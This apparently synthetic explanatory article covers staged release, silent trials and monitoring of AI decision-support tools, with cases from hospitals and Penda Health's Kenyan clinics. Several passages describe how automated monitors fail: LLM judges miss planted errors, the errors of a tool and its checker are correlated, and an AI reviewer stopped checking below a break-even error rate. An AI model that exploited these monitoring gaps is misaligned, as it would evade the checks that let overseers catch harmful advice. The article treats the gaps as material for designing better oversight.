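# Staged deployment and monitoring of AI decision-support tools in high-stakes planning

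## How staged release works and why stakes matter

A decision-support tool is software that proposes, checks or ranks options while a person remains responsible for the decision. Older tools did one narrow job, such as warning a doctor that two drugs interact. Conversational tools run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They take requests and give advice in ordinary language on almost any subject. Organisations now use them to help plan medical treatment, disaster response and military operations, where a bad plan can injure or kill people. Careful organisations therefore release the tools in steps, which is called staged deployment. Each step gives the tool more users, harder tasks or less human review. Before each step there is a gate, which is the evidence the organisation has decided in advance it must have before going ahead.

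### Why a plan is harder to check than an answer

Users can check a chatbot's answer about a drug's maximum dose against a reference, but they have no such reference for a plan, partly because its steps depend on one another. If an evacuation plan wrongly assumes that a bridge is open, the bus routes and fuel deliveries that rely on it are wrong too, even if each looks sensible by itself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how language models handle claims about cause and effect, describes the same danger in business software, where one early misjudgment can become part of a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning.

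Results also arrive late, and some are never observed. If a commander rejects the tool's plan for another and the other works, no one learns how the tool's plan would have gone. Similar problems arise in more routine forecasting. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) proposes a system that would help pharmaceutical companies forecast sales. When a medicine is out of stock, sales records omit the customers who wanted to buy it, so a forecast of high demand looks wrong when it may have been right. The proposed system flags such days and does not estimate the missing demand. It also waits to score a forecast until the sales figures are final, since incomplete records can make a poor forecast look accurate.

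### The stages and their gates

The usual order is offline tests on past cases, a silent trial, a small supervised pilot, wider advisory use, reduced review, and then continued operation with a way to revert. Much the same sequence appears in quite different fields. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long technical introduction to that branch of machine learning, describes a version for software that controls communications networks, and *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes one for software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery.

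Offline tests come first because they are cheap and cannot hurt anyone. The team runs the tool on past cases and has experts judge the output. This exposes serious flaws, and the team can test rare and dangerous cases as often as it likes. However, the team learns little about the conditions in which people will use the tool. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on a large set of past cases but then failed in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

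Testing a tool on old plans carries another risk, because the tester knows how things turned out and that knowledge can leak into the test. A fair replay gives the tool only the information planners had at the time. Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that their early experiments broke this rule (one input included sales from the day being predicted), and they make no accuracy claims based on those experiments.

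The gate after offline testing needs a separate limit for each dangerous kind of error, and a failure on any one of them blocks release, whatever the average score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, gives a short proof that an average score cannot certify safety. Suppose a tool is perfect on nine equally weighted measures and always wrong on the tenth, drug dose. It averages 90%, which is higher than a tool that scores 85% on every measure.

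A tool can pass a test by luck. Even if it makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, its true error rate may be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a team needs about 2,995 cases in a row without an error. Cases that resemble one another count for less, so a hundred recommendations from one hurricane provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials.

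In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from those who decide. *STEP* (2026) cites a count of 75 published silent trials of medical AI. The team learns whether the data arrive in time and whether current cases resemble past ones. A conversational tool needs someone to type the question, so in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) hospital staff made each decision before consulting the chatbot. Because nobody acts on the output, a silent trial can't show how people respond to advice or what would have happened had they followed it. The team sees only where the tool and the planners differ. The tool isn't necessarily wrong in those cases, so the gate should require outside experts to judge a sample of both the disagreements and the agreements. It should also cap the share of cases in which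 the answer came too late to use.

The supervised pilot is the first stage in which the tool can do harm. A few users see its advice, and someone checks all of it. Practical faults surface quickly. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that observers in a Kenyan pilot found delays that earlier testing had missed. Overreliance, which means following a tool's advice when it is wrong, also surfaces quickly. The human tendency behind it is called automation bias. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes two forms of this bias in its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software: acting on bad advice, and failing to act because no prompt came.

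Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole agencies, has published unusually concrete numbers for this stage. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the release of a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings between officers and the people they supervise. In the first phase, one or two officers use it for at most 20 meetings a week, and Recidiviz staff read every output within two business days. The next phase allows five officers and 50 meetings, and staff still review every output. Reviewers grade errors by their consequences. Recording that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite is in the worst class, while assigning an action item to the wrong person is in a milder one. The permitted rate of both errors falls with each phase, and a sustained rise in errors returns the tool to the previous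 phase.

This is a good design, but at 20 meetings a week, collecting the 2,995 clean cases would take almost three years. A small pilot can uncover common faults and bad habits among users, but it cannot show that a disaster is rare. Its gate should therefore use measures that need only a few hundred cases, such as how often users followed advice that reviewers had marked as wrong. Kazemzadeh and Naderi add that the organisation should decide on the eligible users, the review rules and the method of comparison before the pilot begins.

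In wider advisory use, many people across many sites use the tool, each still deciding case by case but no longer under special observation. This scale reveals rarer errors and differences between sites. The danger is reading too much into good results. If outcomes improve, the cause may be the tool or the new staff who arrived the same month, and only a comparison group working without the tool can separate the two. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployment studies, criticizes the practice of citing studies of very different reach as if they supported the same claim. A strong offline score is no evidence that patients do better. Moving beyond this stage should require evidence on outcomes and regular audits in which experts work out the right answer for a sample of cases.

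Under reduced review, some of the tool's output takes effect with no human check, or staff check only a sample. In Recidiviz's third phase, at up to 200 meetings a week, staff read 10% of outputs, including every one that an automated checker has flagged. Such a checker is often a second language model, and the errors it misses are the main risk of this stage. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in 416 records of AI agents working with patient files and had six models look for them. When the models saw only an agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left that answer unchanged, and they also flagged 56% of the correct records. Detection rose to 97% once Ghafouri combined the models with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record. Planting errors is probably the best gate available for this stage, because the organisation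 then knows how many there were to find. A good result justifies lighter review only for the kinds of case in the test.

The last stage has no end date. Performance can drift after release as the cases, the users or the underlying model change. A shift in the incoming cases is a reason to investigate, but only fresh audits can show that accuracy has fallen. The organisation also needs stop rules, which set in advance when to pause, restrict or withdraw the tool, and a named person with the authority to apply them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, treats every promotion as reversible and recommends returning a system to shadow mode when unsupported actions increase. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) adds the milder option of confining the system to lower-risk settings. These measures protect only future cases.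 Restoring an earlier model does not help a patient who has already started a treatment that the newer model proposed.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose a five-stage pathway of this kind for Phorecaster 365: tests on synthetic data, a replay of real company records, shadow operation, a limited pilot with planners, and governed operation with the power to suspend or reverse a release. They have completed only part of the first stage, using 10,950 synthetic daily records that cover six products in five regions over one year. The forecasting engine is a conventional statistical one with no language model, so only the order in which evidence is gathered applies to conversational tools.

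### What makes a task high-stakes

How much evidence should be required at a gate depends on the stakes, which have four parts. Severity is how bad the harm is for each person affected, scale is how many people one mistake can affect, and reversibility is whether anyone can undo the result. The fourth is the time left to catch an error before it takes effect. This deserves more attention than it usually gets, because human review helps little if the reviewer has no time to do it.

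Under the FDA's guidance, oversight depends partly on whether a doctor has time to check the software's advice. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking history and blood tests can be exempt from the agency's device oversight if the doctor can examine the basis of the estimate, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the advice independently, and that automation bias grows under such pressure. The gallbladder review calls for stronger evidence the closer the software's output comes to an irreversible cut.

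### A simple test, and where it breaks

A rough calculation ties the stakes to the decision. Using a tool pays when

gain per use > error rate × chance that review misses the error × loss.

Suppose that using the tool gains 1 unit per case, which might stand for an hour of a planner's time. Suppose also that the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and review misses half of its errors. If each missed error causes a loss of 20, the expected loss per case is 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2, so the tool is worth using. If each missed error causes a loss of 1,000, the same tool has an expected loss of 10 per case, ten times the gain, and is not worth using. For the tool to break even at that loss, review would have to catch 95% of errors.

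In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had answered a case correctly unaided then received wrong advice from a language model. They kept their own answer 64.6% of the time overall, 35% when the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, and 92% when it came without one. At a loss of 1,000, these rates give expected losses of about 7, 13 and 1.6 respectively, so even the 92% rate falls short of break-even. These physicians already knew the right answer, and errors in plans may be harder to catch because a common fault in a plan is a missing step. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8% but that omissions were especially hard to spot.

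The simple test leaves out the cost of review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that review is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss it prevents. In the example above, review prevents half of the expected loss, which comes to 0.2 per case at the lower stakes and 10 at the higher. An organisation can therefore have good reason to reduce review of routine tasks while spending heavily on it where the stakes are higher.

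Another consequence is that reviewers may stop checking as the tool improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on a task where each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking every line saved time only when the error rate was above 4.5%. In nearly every review, the AI checked either every line or none, and it switched near that break-even rate. The experiment did not test people, but if they behave similarly, a tool with a 2% error rate might get hardly any checking, and the "half" in the example would be far too optimistic.

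The test can't be applied when nobody knows the error rate, which is often the case. If an error causes a loss of 1,000 and review misses half of all errors, the error rate has to be below 0.2%, and showing that takes about 1,500 independent cases without a mistake. A hospital might collect that many, but an emergency agency that handles a few large floods a year will not.

Errors can also be correlated, meaning that the tool and its reviewer go wrong on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work through the arithmetic for two AI models. If one has an error rate of 10% and the other 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both fail together 0.5% of the time. If the mistakes overlap completely, the figure is 5%. In general the joint rate is

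*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. With *ρ* at 0.25, roughly what they measured between the answers of different models, the joint rate comes to about 2.1%. A checker that seemed likely to miss one in twenty of the tool's errors would in fact miss one in five. Buying the checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. In forecasting, which is closer to planning, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies, across 568 questions. Human reviewers are no exception, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the point for medicine: a model adds safety as a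 second reader only if it does not fail on the same cases as the clinician.

The test is impractical when losses are catastrophic. If the loss rises to a million, the error rate must be below two in a million, and showing that would take about 1.5 million cases without an error. There are far too few comparable wars or nuclear alerts to test on. The formula also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million as equal to a certain loss of one, but a city that could not recover from the larger loss has good reason to prefer the certain one.

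Better numbers would not answer another objection to expected loss, which is that it adds up gains and harms that fall on different people. Inagaki rejects this for Recidiviz's work, arguing that overall improvement does not justify a worse outcome for any individual. On this view, if the software misquotes someone who then ends up in the wrong custody level, that is a failure however well everyone else fares. Taken literally, the principle would rule out almost any tool, and human note-takers too, yet Recidiviz does release its software. In practice, the principle sets a separate limit on the worst class of error, regardless of how much time the software saves.

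For each task, an organisation can use the tool, restrict it or exclude it. If it uses the tool, it monitors it as described above. If it restricts the tool, it permits only named tasks, users or conditions, such as mandatory human approval. This changes the numbers in the test, because smaller tasks lower the loss and better review lowers the chance of a miss. It can also exclude the tool, however well it performs in trials, because the possible loss is too great or no feasible trial could supply the evidence. All three decisions can apply to one system. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would let planners use their forecasts, but would restrict a release to the products and regions that the evidence supports. They place autonomous purchasing, the allocation of medicines and clinical decisions about individual patients outside the system's intended use from the start.

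## Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial in a hospital is simple in concept. Most of the difficulty is in getting data to the tool on time and deciding what counts as a pass.

### From live data to a decision

The team first freezes the tool, so that every result comes from the same version, and connects it to the hospital's live records. *STEP* describes software for doing this. Three institutions used it to test a model that predicts a tumour mutation from tissue images. At set intervals the software searches for new cases, skips any image it has already processed and sends the rest to the model. If the model crashes, the software records a failure, so the case stays in the results. A tool that is correct for 95% of the patients it processes is much less useful if it never receives the data for one patient in five.

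The software logs each output with the time and the model's version, so staff can identify any prediction that arrived after the doctor had acted. Running the model live also prevents it from using information from the future. This can happen in tests on old records, where staff may have added a final diagnosis later.

Then the team waits for the outcome, which may take hours for an infection or years for a cancer. Tools that draft text often have no such outcome, so Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, suggest that reviewers check the hidden drafts for errors, omissions and unsupported statements, scoring them against a reference answer or a marking guide. The reference can also be wrong. They cite a study in which language models extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for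 nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the staff. Someone therefore has to settle each disagreement before the team counts it as the tool's error.

For a predictive tool, the comparison covers missed cases, false alarms, the number of alerts staff would have received, and any differences between patient groups. If the results are poor, the hospital can adjust the alert threshold, recalibrate the model, test for longer or drop the plan. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for managing medical AI, says that good results alone don't justify showing the output to staff, and that the hospital should also record any unresolved risks.

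A silent trial can show that a tool that looked ready is not. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked urine flow from the kidneys in infants. On past cases, the model had a 0.90 chance of ranking a random affected infant above a random unaffected one. In the silent trial, that chance was 0.50, no better than a coin toss. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the chance was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial data.

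### The Great Ormond Street trial

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London treats children with rare and complex conditions, and it needs to know which beds will soon be free. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) describe a predictive model they built to sort heart patients into short stays of one to three days and long stays of four days or more. The model was a random forest, a conventional method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

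The team developed the model on records from June 2021 to June 2023, holding out 302 patients as a test set. It then ran the model silently from January to June 2024 on all 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services, between 142 and 218 a month. The system stored each prediction where clinicians couldn't see it, and the team later compared it with the child's actual stay.

| Measure | Past cases | Live admissions |
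|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 78% |
| Long stays the model identified | 91% | 82% |
| Short stays the model identified | 79% | 70% |
| "Long" predictions that were right | 90% | 82% |
| "Short" predictions that were right | 80% | 71% |

Rigny and colleagues describe the live results as consistent with the earlier ones, which is generous given that the error rate rose from 12% to about 22%. A change in the mix of patients explains little of this increase. The published rates imply that roughly 63% of the live admissions were long stays, compared with 73% in the test set. If the model had recognised each kind of stay as well as before, the new mix would have raised the error rate only to about 13%.

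However, calling every stay "long" would have been right 73% of the time on the test set and about 63% on the live admissions, so the model beat that crude rule by about 15 points in both periods. Whether the model passed depends on a standard that the hospital should have set beforehand, and the paper doesn't give one.

The paper also does not investigate why accuracy fell. Timing is one possible cause. The team trained the model on everything staff had recorded during a patient's first day, but the live system made its prediction on admission, when much of that record may not have existed yet. If this is the reason, delaying the prediction until the evening might restore some of the lost accuracy, and another silent run could test this with little extra work.

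The trial also compared predictions only with outcomes, not with what ward staff expected, so it is unclear whether the model, at 78% accuracy, is better than asking the nurse in charge. Another model from the same project was more accurate overall than a panel of six clinicians, but that test used 50 past cases. The model could still be useful for planning beds, because staff can revise a wrong forecast the next day, but the same accuracy would be a poor basis for deciding a child's treatment.

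### What the reviews found

Other hospitals have no common standard for judging such a result. The count of 75 silent trials, in 16 countries, comes from a review led by researchers at Adelaide University, with Lana Tikhomirov as corresponding author. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review found huge variation in how teams ran the trials and what they measured, and a lack of clear guidelines. Some fields have hardly any trials. *STEP* describes what its team believes is the only one of the 75 to test a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides.

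Researchers use several names for silent trials and apply them to different kinds of study. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternatives. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* calls itself a "shadow-mode" evaluation, but it used 493 past admissions, which makes it an offline test, and it recommends a live shadow trial as the next step. Anyone reading a report of a silent trial should check whether the tool ran on current patients, and who saw its output and when.

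The evidence on what happens after a silent trial is thinner still. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* searched for peer-reviewed studies, up to February 2026, of medical AI at any stage after development, and included 18. Few of them monitored tools in live use, and those few came mainly from rich countries and were skewed towards radiology. The review suggests that monitoring led to action more readily where hospitals had linked it to a process for correcting problems and to people responsible for doing so. It did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or hospitals' own reports, so it may have missed much of what hospitals do. Failed trials are presumably the least likely to be published, which would make the tools look better than they are.

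Silent trials have no agreed length. In *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* (Dash, Macalalad and colleagues, 2026), a task force of American emergency physicians suggests silent deployment for high-risk tools and shorter silent trials for lower-risk pilots, but leaves each hospital to choose the number of weeks or patients.

### What a hidden tool cannot reveal

Staff never see the tool's advice during a silent trial, so the trial provides no evidence about whether they would rely on it too much or whether it would save time. It can count the alerts a nurse would have received in a shift, but it can't show whether alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, would lead the nurse to stop reading them within a month.

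Habits of this kind can make an accurate tool much less useful. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a while, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled how muting affects a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With muting, the system's score fell to 0.53, again close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off early alerts that counted as false, and muting after those alerts also silenced the later ones that mattered. A hospital can run the same calculation on the log of a silent trial, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well it guesses what staff will do.

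Staff may also lose interest in a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports an emergency department pilot in which the tool caused no safety problem, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks, a decline that no silent trial could have predicted.

A silent trial can, however, measure accuracy without a distortion that affects later stages. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that once staff act on a warning, they may prevent the event that the tool predicted. The prediction then looks like a false alarm, so the tool seems less accurate when it has actually helped. The hospital should keep the silent results as a baseline, since it may never again be able to compare the tool's predictions with patient outcomes that the tool hasn't influenced.

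### Shadowing a conversation

Some language-model tools, such as UC San Diego's sepsis warning system COMPOSER-LLM, run silently without trouble because they take their input from the patient record. When an older statistical model is unsure about a patient, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues ran the system on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024 (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025). It caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, compared with 72.1% on past cases, and 58.2% of its alarms were correct, compared with 52.9%. The similar results are reassuring because notes on a live patient are often incomplete. Two clinicians also reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that in 31 of them there was reason at the time to suspect a bacterial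 infection, so the alarm might have helped even though the patient did not have sepsis.

A conversational tool has no such stream of inputs. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient should stop a medicine before surgery, and the tool replies by asking about the patient's kidneys. In a silent trial the doctor never sees that reply, so they cannot answer it. Any second question the doctor types would follow from their first question, not from the tool's reply. The log would then contain an exchange that no real user would have had, and the trial would not test the later turns, where a misunderstanding can grow.

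The easiest remedy is to test only first questions. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* describes a trial in Singapore in which five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions before putting 80 real questions to a chatbot that advises on preparing patients for surgery. The team later submitted the same questions twice more. The chatbot answered 78 correctly the first time but only 75 correctly all three times, so asking each question only once would have missed some of its unreliability.

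The chatbot got one question wrong every time, advising that a patient stop the diabetes drug empagliflozin one day before surgery instead of three days. The hospital's written protocol had the right rule for that family of drugs but named only a different drug as its example. Once the team added empagliflozin by name, the chatbot answered correctly. The improved accuracy of 97.9% is based on 240 answers to only 80 questions, the same ones as before, including the repaired one, so it is not a result on new cases. Two users entered no patient details, and the chatbot asked for them, but a test of first questions does not cover what happens after that.

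A trial is no longer strictly silent if staff see the advice after they have decided, as in PEACH, but the advice can then help the patient. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach at a hospital in Mainz, Germany, with the panel of specialists that recommends cancer treatment. Two language models wrote recommendations for 17 patients from the case documents, and the panel read them only after making its own. The ethics committee required this order and allowed a change of plan only if a model had raised something the panel had overlooked or misjudged.

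That happened once, when a model flagged a finding on a scan that nobody had followed up. Under strict silence the panel would not have seen the warning. Panel members also judged the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% for the other. Both were small models running on an ordinary laptop, far weaker than the best available now, so the percentages will probably date sooner than the design. The design's weakness is that people who have already committed to a decision may treat advice quite differently from people who are still undecided.

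Hospitals can test a whole conversation with an AI tool by having someone outside the treating team hold it. In *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, 32 emergency patients received their usual care and were invited to give their medical history to ChatGPT-4 while they waited for test results. The follow-up questions and answers were therefore real, but a doctor had already examined these patients, which may have made them better at describing their symptoms. A second language model can instead play the patient and supply as many conversations as the team wants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) used this method but warns that the simulated patient's answers may differ from those of real patients.

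None of these methods shows what undecided staff do with the advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study of this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan, saw a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. As a safeguard, physicians on site assessed and treated the same patients themselves. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. The researchers could compare the plans from before and after the advice without relying on either for treatment, but a physician had to see every patient, and few clinics that want such a tool could spare one for long.

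## A clinical adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Since 2024 it has taken one tool, AI Consult, from an optional button to a randomised trial. Penda's staff treat patients themselves after seeing the tool's advice, whereas the health workers in the Nigerian study left treatment to a physician. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, intern under supervision for another, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

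### From a button to a background check

Penda launched the first version, which used an OpenAI language model, in February 2024. A clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a kind of feedback and read a written reply. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and that 99.5% of clinicians' ratings were positive. But some clinicians skipped the tool when they felt sure of a case, so they got no second opinion from it if they were wrong.

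Estimates of how safe the advice was depended on who judged it. Penda's own quality team scored 99 replies and found none unsafe. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). If 7.8% of replies were also unsafe by the quality team's standard, the team would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in 99, so the two groups almost certainly applied different standards. The panel had major concerns about only 2.5% of replies, and at that rate a review of 99 replies would find none about 8% of the time.

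The panel also judged that clinicians had adopted 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the helpful advice. The 58% figure may exaggerate how much clinicians over-relied on the model, because it would include those who kept their own wrong prescription after the model overlooked or endorsed it. When the researchers rechecked the cases of major concern, most involved the model overlooking or endorsing a mistake, often one already in the clinician's notes. Such false reassurance is still a failure, but it is different from talking a clinician out of a correct plan. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm.

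Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians don't have to ask it for help. The key fields in the patient record are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Whenever a clinician finishes one of these and moves on, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of when to use each warning colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

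A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician may open the alert or ignore it. Red, the most serious warning, is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. They can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

Michigan Public describes a case in which the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard an abnormal sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed the defect without the alert, but that only about half of the tool's suggestions help her.

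Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but Penda relaxed the standard for incomplete medical histories because staff would have learned to ignore constant warnings. It added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. Some faults emerged only in live use. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

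### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran the tool in shadow mode, logging alerts that nobody saw. To see whether the alerts were having any effect, managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a serious warning unresolved.

The tool checks the notes again after each change, so a clinician who deals with a problem will usually turn a red alert yellow or green. A visit counts as left in red if the last check in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, came back red. The left-in-red rate is the share of all visits left in red. Shadow mode let Penda also calculate this rate for clinicians without the tool.

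At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. A rate can be high because clinicians don't see the alerts, dismiss them unread, or read them and disagree. Penda also found that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the warning came too late. Sometimes the tool was at fault. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Better software can make alerts easier to see, and coaching can help when clinicians dismiss them unread, but nobody should press a clinician to follow an alert that is wrong.

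Penda therefore reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound, and in March began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues in each clinic, called peer champions, explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached clinicians weekly. Training sessions used real cases in which a red alert had led to better care. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Each clinician with the tool also received their own left-in-red rate and their ranking among peers, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the shadow-mode group.

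Both groups worked in the same clinics over the same weeks, so the gap is good evidence that the tool and the campaign together changed behaviour. The effect of coaching alone is harder to determine because Penda had also been repairing the software. The campaign also did not work for every clinician. Among those who left the fewest warnings unresolved, the rate fell from 20% to zero, but among those who left the most, it rose again towards the end.

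Whether a lower rate means better care depends on whether the colours track real mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares them with the judgments of independent physicians:

| Share of visits with an error, by final colour | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

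The colours gave managers useful information about diagnosis and treatment but none about the choice of tests. Physicians still found an error in a third of the visits that ended green for treatment.

A deeper problem with the left-in-red rate is that the same model gives the advice and scores the response. A clinician can clear a red alert by giving better care or by writing notes that the model will score well, and either one improves the clinician's individual ranking. In the group with the tool, the share of visits whose first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Penda and OpenAI take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. They may be right, but clinicians could also have been learning how to write for the tool. The left-in-red rate is therefore a good way to check whether warnings reach clinicians, but it doesn't reliably show whether patients are better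 off.

### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI evaluated the same release in a study with a reported total of 39,849 visits. The two groups in the paper, 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to only 39,579. OpenAI's website lists 20,859 visits for the first group, which matches the total, so the paper's figure probably has two digits swapped. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main results, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

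A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

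These are relative reductions. The paper also estimates that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. By the panel's standard, about half of the treatment plans still contained an error with the tool in use. In the first month, before the coaching campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could easily have been due to chance.

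The main weakness is that the physicians judged the records without seeing the patients. If a clinician missed a symptom and so did not record it, a physician reading the notes is unlikely to catch the omission. The tool also encouraged fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. By the end, notes averaged about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a treatment plan contained an error, with an agreement score of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, so it can't explain the result, but a shared preference for thorough notes could.

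A study in Nigeria provides direct evidence for this worry. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* cites the Penda study as one that relied on reviewing records, and compares that method with others on the same Nigerian patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans written with a language model's help, but physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did come back negative. The Nigerian health workers had different training and a different tool, so these findings do not refute Penda's result, but they do show that a review of notes can find an improvement where doctors who examined the patients see little or none.

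Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. In the group treated with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had this information for fewer than 40% of visits. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

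Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who did the rating. Several authors work for Penda.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the release, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the reports concerned deaths, and in both cases the tool had raised red alerts. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the shadow-mode group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen. That clinician had the tool, but early in the release alerts did not always appear, and no one knows whether the clinician saw the warning. Any organisation that runs a tool silently on live patients should decide beforehand whether someone outside the treating team will watch for such warnings.

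### The randomised trial

PATH, a global health nonprofit, announced a separate trial of AI Consult on 11 March 2025, more than five weeks before the first release ended, so the decision to run the trial can't have depended on the results of that release (PATH, 2025). This probably did little harm, since the trial again gave the tool to only half of the clinicians.

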